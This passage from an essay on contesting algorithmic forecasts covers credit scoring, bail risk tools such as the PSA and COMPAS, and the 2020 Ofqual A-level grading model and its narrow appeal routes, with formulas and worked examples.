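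The right doesn't depend on proving a mistake, which matters for people whose outcomes nobody will observe. Cen and Raghavan imagine a court that sentences people by flipping a coin. The court wrongs even the people the coin is correct about, because a coin is an unsuitable way to decide a sentence. A detained defendant can therefore argue that the forecast wasn't good enough to justify detention, and he doesn't have to show that he would have come to court.

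A person claiming the right would first show that the decision-maker had neglected one of the three considerations. The decision-maker could reply that doing better would cost too much or unduly harm others, and the person could then propose a better procedure that avoids those problems. Our applicant could say that the lender ignored nine years of rent payments and propose that it check with her landlord. She might well win a second look, but showing that the lender took too little care doesn't show that her risk is below 20%. Cen and Raghavan also leave open how to measure harm, and a lender will say that refusing a loan calls for very little care.

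American courts have been less demanding. Cen and Raghavan discuss Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin judge sentenced to six years in prison after consulting a risk score produced by a secret method. Loomis argued that this violated his right to an individualised sentence. In 2016 the state's supreme court ruled against him, partly because he could have denied or explained the information that went into the score. Cen and Raghavan object that this puts a heavy burden on the defendant, and that a tool's average accuracy doesn't show that it suits that defendant.

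### All judgement generalises

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer defends decisions by generalisation. Harvard Magazine's *Profiling, Good and Bad* (2004) reports his example of insurers, who set drivers' premiums from group statistics with little public objection. In a passage quoted in course slides from Data Responsibly, he argues that even judgements that seem direct or individualised rely heavily on generalisations from past experience, and that "all evidence is in the final analysis probabilistic". Liu and Liang (2020) make a similar point with the example of overhearing two people call each other "sweetie". This suggests a relationship only because people who use the word to each other are usually in one, although it seems to be evidence about those two people in particular.

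The applicant's best evidence also depends on what other people did. Her payslip matters to a lender because people with higher incomes tend to default less, and her rent record matters because people who have reliably paid one large bill for nine years tend to pay others. A manager who interviews her and finds her trustworthy is comparing her with people he has met before. The lender would therefore be relying on what strangers did even if it approved her.

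Schauer seems right about this, and it answers the complaint that the lender generalised at all. But a generalisation can still be bad. *Generalizing Disability*, an essay on Schauer's book, cites two legal scholars, Tussman and tenBroek, who accepted classification in general but objected to categories that the evidence doesn't support or that rest on characteristics the law forbids using.

His argument also makes it harder for the lender to ignore the rent record. If the rent record and the credit file are the same kind of evidence, the lender can't exclude the rent record by saying that its system deals only in statistics. It needs another reason, such as the cost of checking the record.

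### Overruling evidence

Freiesleben and colleagues define overruling evidence as facts $E$ that the model doesn't use and that would reverse the decision if it did:

$$\mathbf{1}[\,P(Y=1 \mid X) > \tau\,] \;\neq\; \mathbf{1}[\,P(Y=1 \mid X, E) > \tau\,],$$

where $X$ stands for the model's inputs, $Y=1$ for default and $\tau$ for the cut-off. An applicant who offers such evidence can accept that the refusal was right given $X$. She argues that it is wrong given everything now known. Freiesleben and colleagues rest this on the principle of total evidence, which the philosopher Rudolf Carnap put forward in 1947 and which holds that people should base their beliefs on all the evidence available to them.

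In the earlier example, 100 applicants all score 24%, and 76 of them would repay. Twenty of the 100 can show a long, clean rent record, and only 2 of those 20 would default. A lender that ignores rent refuses all 100 and is wrong about the 76 who would repay. A lender that considers rent approves the 20 and is wrong about 60 people, the 2 who default and the 58 good borrowers it turns away. If it earns 1 unit on a good loan and loses 4 on a default, it also gains 10 units.

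Freiesleben and colleagues offer a theorem to show that this is no accident. They suppose that the forecasts are optimal, meaning that they equal the real probabilities given the facts used. Then

$$P\big(d_{X,E} \neq d^*\big) \;\leq\; P\big(d_X \neq d^*\big),$$

where $d_X$ is the decision using the model's inputs alone, $d_{X,E}$ the decision that also uses the extra facts, and $d^*$ the decision that matches the true outcome. In words, using more evidence leads to no more wrong decisions on average. The reasoning is that a forecaster with extra facts can always ignore them, so the best use of them can't be worse than not having them.

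The proof works only if the cut-off produces the fewest possible mistakes, which in general means a cut-off of 50%. Our lender's cut-off is 20%, so new evidence can increase the number of mistakes. If 100 applicants score 18%, the lender approves them all and makes 18 mistakes. Suppose new evidence then splits them into two groups of 50, with 5 people who would default in the first and 13 in the second. The second group's risk is 26%, so the lender refuses all of them, including 37 who would have repaid. It now makes 42 mistakes, though its profit rises from 10 units to 25. At a 20% cut-off, new evidence can't increase the total cost of the mistakes if each default counts four times as much as each good borrower refused.

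Appeals avoid this problem because the people who appeal have already been refused. If evidence correctly lowers the estimate of someone's risk to 20% or less, refusing her would be a mistake at least 80% of the time, while approving her would be a mistake at most 20% of the time. Each such reversal reduces both the expected number of mistakes and the harm they do.

The evidence doesn't have to be very strong if the score is near the cut-off. By Bayes' rule, our applicant needs a fact that is about 1.3 times as common among people with her inputs who repay as among those who default. Nine years of paying rent on time is plausibly such a fact. An applicant who scored 60% would need a fact that is six times as common among those who repay as among those who default.

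The lender probably has no data on rent, so it can't calculate these ratios. Freiesleben and colleagues recognise that this reverses the usual roles, so the applicant has to explain why her evidence changes her risk enough, and the two sides end up negotiating. They think lenders should be especially willing to listen when the model forecasts poorly or is very uncertain about the person.

### When applicants choose what to send

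The theorem compares using a fact for everyone with using it for no one. In an appeal, applicants decide which facts the lender sees, and they will send the ones that help them.

Suppose the lender agrees to consider a letter from a landlord, and 100 refused applicants send good ones. Forty of them have had one landlord and always paid him on time, and 4 of these would default. The other 60 have had two landlords, paid one on time and fell behind with the other, and 18 of these would default. The lender can't tell the two groups apart from their letters, and 22% of the 100 would default. A lender that takes the letters at face value will lose money, and one that realizes some applicants chose which landlord to ask will refuse all 100, including the 40 whose risk is only 10%.

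Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues (2020) analyse this problem in *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data*, using the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests. A college can't distinguish an applicant who took only the ACT from one who took both tests and is hiding a bad SAT score. In their example, applicants with a high ACT score and no SAT score deserve admission, but applicants with a high ACT score and a low SAT score don't. If the college admitted the first group, the second group could get in by leaving out their SAT scores. Its best policy is therefore to reject both groups, even though the applicants who took only the ACT hid nothing.

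The difficulty arises only because some people lack the item for innocent reasons. If everyone had taken both tests, the college could reject anyone who left one out. Krishnaswamy and colleagues therefore look for rules under which hiding something never helps. They prove that every such rule is equivalent to a set of simpler rules, each of which requires certain items and rejects anyone who leaves one out. The applicant gets the best result that any of these simpler rules gives her. A lender could do something similar by accepting rent records only if the applicant supplies one for every address in the last five years, and checking the list against the addresses on her credit file. Our applicant, who had one flat for nearly the whole period, would lose nothing. Someone who has never rented couldn't use rent records, but she would be no worse off than before.

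Another protection is an opponent who looks for the missing facts. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) describes a 1996 model by Froeb and Kobayashi in which two litigants each produce evidence for a jury that naively treats it as a random selection. When both sides produce evidence, the jury reaches the decision it would have reached with full information. A loan appeal has no such opponent unless the lender's staff do some checking, and then the lender acts as both opponent and judge. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that their account assumes the two sides want the same thing, as when a reliable borrower wants to prove their reliability and the lender wants to know about it. That assumption fails when a borrower expects to default but still wants the loan.

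A lender is therefore justified in asking for complete records and giving less weight to selected ones, but not in refusing to look at any new evidence.

### Generalising and refusing to hear more

AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination* describes a Finnish case in which a man in his thirties tried to buy building materials online on credit in 2015 and was refused by the company Svea Ekonomi. He had no record of missed payments, so a scoring service had rated him by how often people of his age, gender, mother tongue and place of residence had poor credit records. Nobody had asked about his income. He would have got the credit if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. The company admitted that such an assessment may differ a great deal from an applicant's own situation.

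In 2018 Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal prohibited the practice and threatened the company with a fine of €100,000. The tribunal objected partly to generalisations based on traits that the law protects and partly to what the company left out. Equinet (2018), a network of European equality bodies, summarises the ruling as a finding of discrimination because nobody had assessed the man's own solvency. Even if the company had dropped gender and language from the score, it would still have known nothing about his income, and checking his income would not have restored the points he lost for being a man who spoke Finnish.

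The lender's model uses lawful inputs, so our applicant has no good complaint that it judged her by what similar people did. She can argue about which people are similar, but she will need data on another group. Her stronger complaint is that the lender won't consider her nine years of rent, which is the same sort of evidence as her credit file and could easily move her forecast from 24% to below 20%. The lender can answer that checking the rent would cost more than the loan is worth, or that it can't trust the record, and she can dispute both answers with facts. If the lender does consider the rent and her forecast is still above 20%, she no longer has this complaint.

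She could have made the same complaint about the £25,000 minimum income, which takes no account of her rent record either.

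## Whether rules and human judgement are any easier to appeal

The lender presumably chose that minimum because it expected people who earn less than £25,000 to default more often. If so, the minimum also rests on a forecast, which the lender made once and applies to everybody. Many stated criteria rest on forecasts in this way. A car-hire firm that refuses drivers under 25 expects them to have more accidents, and a bank that caps debt payments at a share of income expects borrowers above the cap to miss more payments.

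Public bodies sometimes replace individual forecasts with a rule. Personal Independence Payment (PIP) is a UK benefit that helps people with the extra costs of long-term disability. Until April 2026, awards lasted from nine months to ten years, depending partly on how likely officials thought the claimant's needs were to change. Most new awards to people aged 25 or over now last four years, according to official statistics in *Personal Independence Payment* (2026). The four-year term still reflects an assumption about how quickly needs change, but officials now apply the same assumption to most claimants.

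Officials also make forecasts when they have no rule to apply. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges' decisions about bail* describes deciding whether to demand money bail as "at its heart, a prediction". If stated criteria are implicit forecasts, and officials forecast for reasons nobody can inspect, then a refusal based on a model may be no harder to appeal than the refusals it replaces.

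The objection is right that rules wrong people too. Suppose 22% of applicants who earn less than £25,000 would default. A minimum income of £25,000 then turns away 78 good borrowers in every 100 people it excludes, and none of them can win an appeal by arguing that they would have repaid, because the condition is income. In this respect, our applicant is better off with the 24% forecast, which makes her nine years of rent payments relevant. The minimum still has the advantage that a payslip can settle a dispute about it.

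### Forecasts, opacity and machines

Complaints about algorithms often combine three separate features of a decision. It can rest on a forecast or on a stated criterion. It can be simple, so that the person can follow the steps from the facts to the result, or it can be opaque. And either a human or a machine can work out the result. Every combination exists:

| | Stated criterion | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
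| **Simple, human** | New York's 2020 bail law, under which judges released people without bail according to the charge | The risk worksheet that Virginia officials fill in for judges who sentence nonviolent offenders |
| **Simple, machine** | Software that checks benefit claims against published eligibility rules | The PSA bail score in Utah, which a computer works out from a published points table |
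| **Opaque, human** | American copyright rulings on fair use, in which judges cite more factors than they seem to apply | Bail that Utah judges set from a paper file, without a PSA score |
| **Opaque, machine** | Convictions of British postmasters for theft, based on faulty accounting software | COMPAS, a commercial tool that forecasts reoffending by a secret method |

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a forecast that anyone can recompute. Utah Courts' *Utah Public Safety Assessment Frequently Asked Questions* explains that a computer calculates it when a jail books a defendant, and that the inputs and their weights are public. The points tables appear in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020). On the scale for missing court, a defendant gets one point for a pending charge, one for an earlier conviction and two for a single missed hearing in the past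 two years. A defendant with all three has four points, which convert to a score of 4 out of 6. If he shows that the missed hearing was someone else's, he has two points and a score of 3.

The tool also contains something like an age limit. Its scale for new arrests adds two points for anyone aged 22 or younger. A 22-year-old with a pending charge and no convictions has five points, which gives him a score of 4. At 23, with the same record, he would have three points and a score of 3.

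COMPAS, the tool in the Loomis case, offers no such check. It uses more than 130 undisclosed variables, according to *Psychological AI*, and *Pretrial Assessments*, from NAPSA, an association of American pretrial agencies, quotes researchers who complain that the company won't share its factors or weights. A defendant who finds a false entry in his record can't tell whether it changed his score. The company could fix this by publishing its method, but that wouldn't help him show that he would have stayed out of trouble. That difficulty comes from forecasting, and a defendant assessed with the PSA faces it too.

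The postmasters' cases show how much harm opacity can do even without a forecast. Whether money was missing from their branches was a question about the past, but the evidence was inside accounting software that they couldn't examine. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* recounts how courts convicted hundreds of them over about twenty years. Investigators eventually exposed the software's faults, and Parliament quashed many of the convictions in 2024.

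Automated systems use only the inputs their designers chose, so this limit affects someone whose benefits a computer calculates from published rules as much as someone with a credit score.

### How judges forecast

A judge's forecast can be even harder to inspect than COMPAS. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in four Utah counties that decided at random whether the judge would see a defendant's PSA score. Judges there made the first bail decision without a hearing, so neither the defendant nor a lawyer could speak. They read the charges and a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, usually a paragraph or two long, and searched the defendant's criminal history if they chose to. A defendant could recompute the tool's recommendation but had no way to recompute the judge's decision. In 52.7% of the cases decided without the score, the judge demanded cash bail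 although the tool would have recommended release.

The judges may still have noticed something the tool missed. Among the defendants the tool would have released, 14.0% of those who had to post cash bail were rearrested within two years, compared with 9.8% of those the judges released. But cash bail can change what people do later, so the gap doesn't show that the judges forecast well.

The bail decisions of Houston's magistrates leave more to inspect. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 22,361 decisions by 21 magistrates. For each magistrate, they looked for short decision trees, each a sequence of a few yes-or-no questions, that would reproduce the decisions. For 17 of the 21, a tree matched at least 85% of the cases. That figure overstates the trees' accuracy, because the researchers had first removed the 18% of cases that none of the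 good trees could predict.

The removed cases matter most for appeals. Manchanda and colleagues read the paperwork for 100 of them, and every one was explained by an error on a form, a record from outside the county, or a detail missing from the database. One defendant explained that he had missed court because he was in custody elsewhere, and the magistrate released him. Our applicant wants the lender to consider this kind of overruling evidence, and the magistrate could do so without anyone redesigning a model. The researchers could find this evidence because the magistrates had to write down their reasons.

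The outcome also depended heavily on which magistrate heard the case. The same magistrate decided similar cases alike about 76% of the time, but two different magistrates did so only about 55% of the time. The decision trees for two of the magistrates gave opposite answers in 94% of cases with defendants aged 24 or younger. Facts missing from the database could explain some of these differences, but probably not all. A defendant who draws the stricter magistrate has a real grievance but would need thousands of other people's files to prove it. Two lenders with different models can disagree in the same way, but a single lender's model gives everyone with the same inputs the same score.

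### Whether judges or models forecast better

If an appeal replaces a score with a person's judgement, it matters which is more accurate. The best-known comparison is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, working paper 2017, journal article 2018), a study of bail in New York City. Nobody knows how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, so the researchers used the court's random assignment of cases to judges who differed in leniency. They simulated what would have happened if a machine-learning model had chosen whom to release. They estimated that the model could have cut crime, measured mainly as failure to appear, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime.

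The judges had particular trouble with the riskiest defendants. They released people with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as people with a predicted risk of 48%, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review (2026) in *Man and Machine*. They gave too much weight to the current charge, treating high-risk people leniently if the charge was minor and low-risk people harshly if it was serious. A model trained only to imitate the judges outperformed them, probably because it copied their general approach without their inconsistency.

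Later research is more mixed. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Rambachan (2024) reanalysed the New York data and estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes about risk. Using a model in the cases where judges made those mistakes improved decisions, but whether replacing every decision would help depended on how one weighed jail against crime. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most did no better than chance. The remaining 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add that the better judges seemed to pick out useful details from the case reports, such as aggravating circumstances, while the weaker ones jailed people for having an out-of-state address, which predicts little.

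*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, and found that following the PSA's recommendations automatically would have produced more errors than the judge made, whether or not the judge saw the score. In particular, it would have imposed cash bail on more people who would have stayed out of trouble. The tool was harsher than the judge in Dane County and more lenient than the judges in Utah, so neither result is strong evidence about tools or judges in general.

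The simple tools that courts use are also weaker than the model in the New York simulation appears to be. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools that scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a common measure of accuracy. A tool that scores 0.70 has a 70% chance of ranking a defendant who went on to fail as riskier than one who didn't. Guessing would score 0.50. Ordinary people don't reliably do better than such tools. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) repeated an experiment in which untrained people had matched an algorithm at predicting reoffending. People matched the algorithm again on the original data, but algorithms did better on three other datasets, especially when people weren't told after each guess whether they had been right.

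An appeal body therefore can't assume that a person will forecast better than the model. It has a better reason to prefer the person when they have relevant information that isn't among the model's inputs, as the Houston magistrate did.

### Testing a model and questioning a judge

Defenders of models argue that a model is easier to hold to account than a judge because anyone with access can test it. An auditor can give it 10,000 applications, change one input in each and see which decisions change. If our applicant's file omits her weekend job, the lender can add it and run the model again. A manager who has already formed a view of her can't reconsider the application as if for the first time. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, emphasises this precision, since a score of 0.73 against a threshold of 0.80 can be tested exactly and human judgements rarely can.

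The argument is good, but it needs two qualifications. First, testing requires access, which the lender controls. Stewart points out that people who can't test a model have no other way to probe it, whereas a human decision-maker can face cross-examination. Second, a test shows how the model treats its inputs, not whether refused applicants would have repaid. Researchers can also test judges to a limited extent, as Manchanda and colleagues did in Houston, but only on the cases the judges heard. The Houston study was possible only because a court settlement had opened the records.

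*When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, objects to comparing a model with a single human mind. Decisions about credit, jobs and college places have usually come from bureaucracies, in which several people follow formal rules, keep records and hear complaints. Institutions adopted these procedures partly because individuals are biased and inconsistent. The chapter quotes the legal scholar Katherine Strandburg, who argues that institutions require reasons "precisely because human decision makers are inscrutable and prone to bias and error". On this account, judges must give reasons because nobody can see inside their heads, so the inscrutability of human judgement can't excuse a model's owner from giving any.

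Models deserve special concern even though humans are opaque too. The fair comparison for the 24% forecast is a lending department with a written policy, a file on the applicant and someone who can correct it. If the lender replaces all of that with an online form and a score, the applicant loses something, even if the score is more accurate than the department was.

The account is less convincing where the bureaucracy never offered much protection, as with Utah's paper files. Written reasons can also mislead. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe research on American trademark cases in which courts listed up to thirteen factors but seemed to decide by two. Even when a rule is clear, the reason for it may not be. Barocas and his co-authors cite a study of American housing authorities that gave veterans priority over households with heavier rent burdens and rarely explained why, although helping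 those households seems closer to the purpose of the aid. If the authorities had used a model, they would have had to name a target, and an applicant could have argued that it was the wrong one.

### How often appeals succeed under stated criteria

Benefit appeals show how people fare when they challenge human decisions based on published criteria. A health professional usually assesses people who claim Personal Independence Payment (PIP), and an official then decides whether they qualify for help with daily living or mobility. In April to June 2026, tribunals in Great Britain overturned 67% of the PIP decisions they heard, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026). The figure was 46% for Employment and Support Allowance, which supports people whose illness limits their work, and 45% for Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes. Tribunals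 took an average of 37 weeks to close a benefit case.

The 67% covers only appeals that reached a hearing, not all PIP decisions. Of the 3.6 million initial decisions that followed an assessment between 2021 and 2025, claimants had appealed 7% by March 2026, and tribunals had overturned 3% at a hearing. Before appealing, claimants must ask the department to reconsider, which removes some bad decisions, and the department conceded another 19% of appeals before a hearing. People with strong cases are also more likely to persist, though nobody knows how many of those who gave up would have won. Still, when people take a refusal all the way to a hearing, a tribunal that looks at the facts again often disagrees with the official.

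Stated criteria help, because a claimant can describe what happens when she tries to wash or cook and bring a letter from her doctor. But appeals can overturn human forecasts too. An asylum decision depends largely on what would happen to a person if the government sent them back, which nobody can observe if they stay. In the same quarter, judges allowed 39% of the asylum and protection appeals they decided, not far below the rate for Universal Credit. The comparison is rough, because people appeal for different reasons and many asylum cases depend on whether the person's account of past events is true. The appeals were also slow, taking 72 weeks on average. Still, thousands of people a year ask a judge to replace an official's forecast with a better-informed one, and many succeed. They have to show enough risk on the evidence before the judge, but they don't have to prove what would have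 happened.

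## The 2020 exam grades in the United Kingdom

In August 2020, nearly 300,000 A-level students in England received forecast grades instead of exam grades. Unlike refused asylum seekers, they couldn't ask a judge to re-examine the evidence. The case is unusually well documented because the regulator, Ofqual, has published its formulas, its appeal figures and much criticism of its own approach.

Students in England usually take GCSE exams at 16 and A levels at 18. A-level grades run from A* down to E, with U for a fail, and most university offers depend on them. A student who misses an offer by a single grade can lose the place, according to the Economics Observatory. Because nobody took the 2020 exams, Ofqual couldn't observe the true outcome for any student, whereas a lender can see whether the people it approves repay.

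### What the minister asked for

Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, announced on 18 March that the summer exams would not take place. Williamson (2020), in *Letter from Secretary of State for Education to Sally Collier*, then directed Ofqual, which Collier ran, to ensure as far as possible that "the distribution of grades follows a similar profile to that in previous years". He also told Ofqual to create an appeal process that would only check whether the exam boards had used the right data and applied the method correctly, and would not overturn teachers' judgement of individual students. By 31 March, he had therefore decided roughly how many good grades there would be and how students could dispute them, before anyone had chosen a model. Ofqual (2020) took up both instructions in its reply of 15 April and began a public consultation.

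Ofqual asked schools and colleges to estimate the grade each student would most likely have achieved in each subject, and to rank all their students in the subject, almost always without ties. Ofqual explained in *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) that research suggests teachers rank students more accurately than they predict grades, and that their predictions tend to be generous. If Ofqual had accepted the teachers' grades, 37.7% of A-level entries would have earned an A or A*, up from 25.2% in 2019. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had generally predicted how their students would do on a good day. Each of those predictions may be reasonable, but together they overstate the results, because every year some students have a bad day.

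Ofqual also expected some schools to grade more generously than others, so a student at a strict school would get a lower grade than an equally good student at a lenient one. This is a good reason to adjust teachers' grades, but it doesn't determine how to adjust them.

Schools submitted their rankings without knowing exactly how the exam boards would use them. Cuthbert (2020), in *A-Levels 2020*, writes that a parliamentary committee asked Ofqual to publish its method immediately. Ofqual refused, because schools could then have worked out the grades. It outlined the method on 21 July and published the full details on results day.

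### How the model assigned grades

The exam boards ran Ofqual's model separately for each subject in each school. They started with the grades that the school's students had achieved in the subject over the previous three years, and adjusted these if the 2020 students had better or worse GCSE results than their predecessors. They then assigned the resulting grades to students in the order of the teachers' ranking. For most students, the boards did not use the teachers' predicted grades.

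The model calculates the share of the class that should get each grade $k$ or better:

$$P_k = c_k + r\,(q_k - p_k)$$

- $c_k$ is the share of the school's past students who got grade $k$ or better.
- $q_k$ is the share of this year's students who would get it if they did as well as students with similar GCSE results do nationally.
- $p_k$ is the same national estimate for the school's past students.
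- $r$ is the fraction of students with usable GCSE records, either this year or in the past, whichever is lower.

The national estimates come from a table of past results. Ofqual sorted students into ten groups by average GCSE grade and recorded each group's grades in the subject. In its example table, 36.1% of the top group got an A* and 78.6% got at least an A. In the fifth group, the figures were 0.5% and 6.7%.

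Suppose a school has a class of 20 in some subject, and 60 students took the subject there over the previous three years. They got 3 As, 12 Bs, 21 Cs, 15 Ds, 6 Es and 3 Us, and nobody got an A*. This year's class resembles the earlier ones except that one student has outstanding GCSE results, which put her in the top group instead of the fifth. Her teachers rank her first and predict an A*. GCSE records exist for 18 of the 20 students and 57 of the 60 past ones, so $r$ is 0.9. As one of 18, she raises the expected share of A* grades by (36.1 − 0.5) ÷ 18, or about 2.0 percentage points, which $r$ reduces to 1.8. The same calculation for the other grades gives:

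| Grade or better | Past students | GCSE adjustment | This year's class | Ranks that get exactly this grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 0% | +1.8 | 1.8% | none |
| A | 5% | +3.6 | 8.6% | 1–2 |
| B | 25% | +3.4 | 28.4% | 3–6 |
| C | 60% | +2.0 | 62.0% | 7–12 |
| D | 85% | +0.7 | 85.7% | 13–17 |
| E | 95% | +0.1 | 95.1% | 18–19 |
| U | 100% | 0 | 100% | 20 |

The last column is based on each student's position in the class, which is their rank minus 0.5, divided by 20. The first student is at 2.5%, the second at 7.5%, and so on. Each student gets the highest grade whose share reaches that position. The top student needs an A* share of at least 2.5%, but the class has 1.8%, so she gets an A.

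If she had been an ordinary student, the shares would have stayed at their past levels, and the students ranked second and sixth would have got a B and a C. Her GCSE results therefore raise two classmates by a grade each but do not get her the A* her teachers predicted. The Economics Observatory describes the reverse case, in which a student who did badly at GCSE because of illness can lower a classmate's A-level grade. The student ranked last in our class gets a U because 3 of 60 earlier students failed, even if his teachers expected everyone to pass.

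These grades were provisional. The exam boards then placed students from all schools on a common scale with 100 marks per grade and set national grade boundaries so that overall results matched a national prediction. On that scale, our top student has 589 marks and an A* provisionally starts at 600. She would get an A* only if the A* boundary dropped by at least 11 marks.

Her A may be the right grade. In Ofqual's table, nearly two-thirds of students with GCSE results like hers don't get an A*. But her teachers have also seen two years of her A-level work, and the model uses that work only to put her first in the ranking. Ofqual considered forecasting from each student's own GCSE results but rejected the idea. *Standardisation of grades in general qualifications in summer 2020* (2020) explains that the correlation between GCSE and A-level results, which ranges from 0.57 to 0.71, is too weak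 for predicting individual grades. That is a fair objection to relying on her GCSEs alone, but it doesn't justify relying on the grades of 60 other people, which are even weaker evidence of how she would have done.

### Small classes

Past results are a poor guide to a class of four, so Ofqual gave more weight to teachers' grades when numbers were small. It measured size with an average of this year's entry and the total entry in the past data:

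$$H = \left(\frac{0.5}{n_{\text{now}}} + \frac{0.5}{n_{\text{past}}}\right)^{-1}$$

Students received their teachers' grades if $H$ was below 5 and the model's grades if it was above 15. In between, the exam boards combined the two, with the weight on teachers' grades falling steadily from 100% to zero as $H$ rose. For example, a class of 8 with 24 past students has an $H$ of 12, so the teachers' grades count for 30%.

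The thresholds of five and fifteen applied to $H$, which depends on the numbers of both current and past students, although newspapers reported them as class sizes. If a school enters the same number of students every year, its $H$ is one and a half times its class size. At such a school, classes of three or fewer kept their teachers' grades, and teachers' grades had no effect in classes of ten or more.

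Because teachers' grades were generous, students in small classes gained. In German, about 70% of schools and colleges had few enough entries to use teachers' grades outright, and the share of A and A* grades was 15.8 points above Ofqual's prediction. In mathematics, only 9% had so few entries, and the share was 0.4 points above the prediction. Of the main types of school, independent schools gained most. Their share of A and A* grades rose from 43.9% to 48.6%, compared with a rise from 20.5% to 20.8% in sixth-form and further education colleges. In 2019, the share had not changed by more than 1.9 points at any type of school. The Economics Observatory notes that the average independent school enters 64 students for A levels and the average sixth-form college 685, so independent schools are more likely to have small classes.

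Ofqual foresaw the problem. It could have kept national results steady by marking down everyone in larger classes, but decided that it would be worse to penalise them for other students' luck. Letting national results rise protected students in larger classes from lower grades, but left them at a disadvantage when competing for university places with students from small classes who had kept their teachers' predictions.

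### The grades of 13 August

When the exam boards issued A-level results on 13 August, about 281,000 of the 718,276 grades (39.1%) were lower than teachers had predicted. Of all grades, 35.6% were one grade lower, 3.3% were two lower and 0.2% were three or more lower. Another 58.7% matched the teachers' prediction and 2.2% exceeded it. Ofqual emphasised that 96.4% of results were within one grade of the prediction, but a drop of one grade is often enough to lose a student a university place.

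Exam results usually differ from teachers' predictions by more than this. Ofqual cites a 2005 study by Dhillon of 60,824 A-level results, in which about half matched the teacher's estimate and 8.8% differed by two grades or more. The comparison is rough, because teachers in 2020 made their estimates for a different purpose, but it suggests that the size of the changes doesn't explain the anger about them. Ofqual later concluded that people accept such gaps in a normal year because they result from the students' own work. In 2020, students who got lower grades than they expected couldn't ask an examiner to look at their papers again, as they normally could, because they hadn't sat the exams.

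Ofqual had tested the model by forecasting the 2019 results. In classes of at least ten, the forecast was within one grade for more than 90% of students in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. Because the test assumed that the ranking within each school was correct, it could check how many As a school should get much better than which students should get them, which is what a student would want to appeal.

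The differences between groups of students barely changed. Students eligible for free school meals, a common measure of low family income, earned an A or A* in 18.0% of entries, compared with 18.1% in 2019. Other students' share rose from 24.2% to 25.1%. But when Ofqual grouped students by the deprivation of their neighbourhood, the poorest third gained slightly more than the richest third. Black students' share of A and A* grades rose from 16.4% to 17.7%, and white students' from 24.7% to 25.5%. Ofqual found no evidence that the process had introduced bias.

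That conclusion seems fair for the question Ofqual was asking, which was whether the gaps resembled those of earlier years. But a model that carries forward each school's past results is likely to reproduce those gaps. Unfairness to individuals can also cancel out within a group. If our top student lost an A* that she deserved and a classmate gained an A that he didn't, neither error would show in the class average.

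### Why a strong student had no ground of appeal

None of the 20 students in our class could appeal personally, because Ofqual accepted appeals only from schools and colleges. Under the original rules, the school had to show that someone had used the wrong data or made an administrative error. The outstanding student's school could show neither, because the 60 past grades and her GCSE results were accurate, her teachers had ranked her first, and the exam board had done the arithmetic correctly.

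Ofqual widened the grounds for appeal on 6 August, a week before results. According to Whittaker's *Exams 2020* (2020), a school could now appeal if its earlier students were a poor guide to this year's, for example because a single-sex school had become mixed, its leadership had changed significantly, or it had suffered a fire or flood. It could also appeal if it had expected a very different pattern of grades, including where the model had affected unusually able students outside the range of the school's recent results.

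On a generous reading, this covers our top student, since nobody at her school had got an A* in three years. But the school would have to argue this, and Ofqual expected that in most cases only data for the whole school or college would show the problem. Cuthbert thought that most schools wouldn't be able to meet the requirement and that the rule still gave individuals no way to appeal. He also assumed that schools would have to pay a fee.

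The third-ranked student is worse off. Suppose his teachers predicted an A and the model gave him a B. Other students at the school had got As, so he didn't fall outside its usual pattern, and the new grounds don't cover him. His best evidence is the work that led his teachers to predict an A, but no ground of appeal allowed an exam board to consider it.

Williamson had justified the narrow rules as a way to keep appeals from overturning teachers' professional judgement. But the model had already overturned the teachers' grades in 39% of entries, so the rules mostly protected the model's grades. Cuthbert and Dennis Sherwood, an independent analyst, argued in July that an appeal against an unfair grade would restore the teachers' judgement that the model had overturned.

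A student who suspected that a teacher had ranked him low out of prejudice could complain of malpractice, first to the school and then to the exam board. Ofqual treated this as separate from an appeal. The student could also request his data, but the school had a month to reply, and by then many universities would have filled their places.

On results day, the government tried to add a third route. In a second *Letter from Secretary of State for Education to Sally Collier*, Williamson (2020) directed Ofqual to let schools appeal for any student whose grade in a valid mock exam was higher than the calculated one. If the appeal succeeded, the student would receive the mock grade. Williamson called the combination of the calculated grade, the mock appeal and the chance to sit an autumn exam a "triple lock". The autumn exam gave students a way to prove the forecast wrong, but usually too late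 for that year's university entry.

Allowing appeals based on mock exam grades was a large change in principle, because the mock was the first evidence of a student's own A-level work that an appeal could have used. But some students had never taken a valid mock, as Williamson acknowledged. Also, only students with high mock grades would appeal, so grades would rise for those whose schools happened to give an easy mock. The route never came into use. Ofqual's rules after the reversal, set out in *Summary guidance on appeals, malpractice and maladministration complaints* (2020), don't include mock results among the grounds of appeal.

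### Legal challenges and automated decisions

Campaigners were raising money for legal action against Ofqual before results day. A student who went to court could have argued that the appeal process was unfair. Cuthbert and Sherwood had suggested this, saying it would offend natural justice to defend an unfair grade because a perverse process had followed its own rules. Such a case would have avoided the weakness of judicial review described earlier, because the judge would have had to assess the procedure, not decide what grade the student deserved.

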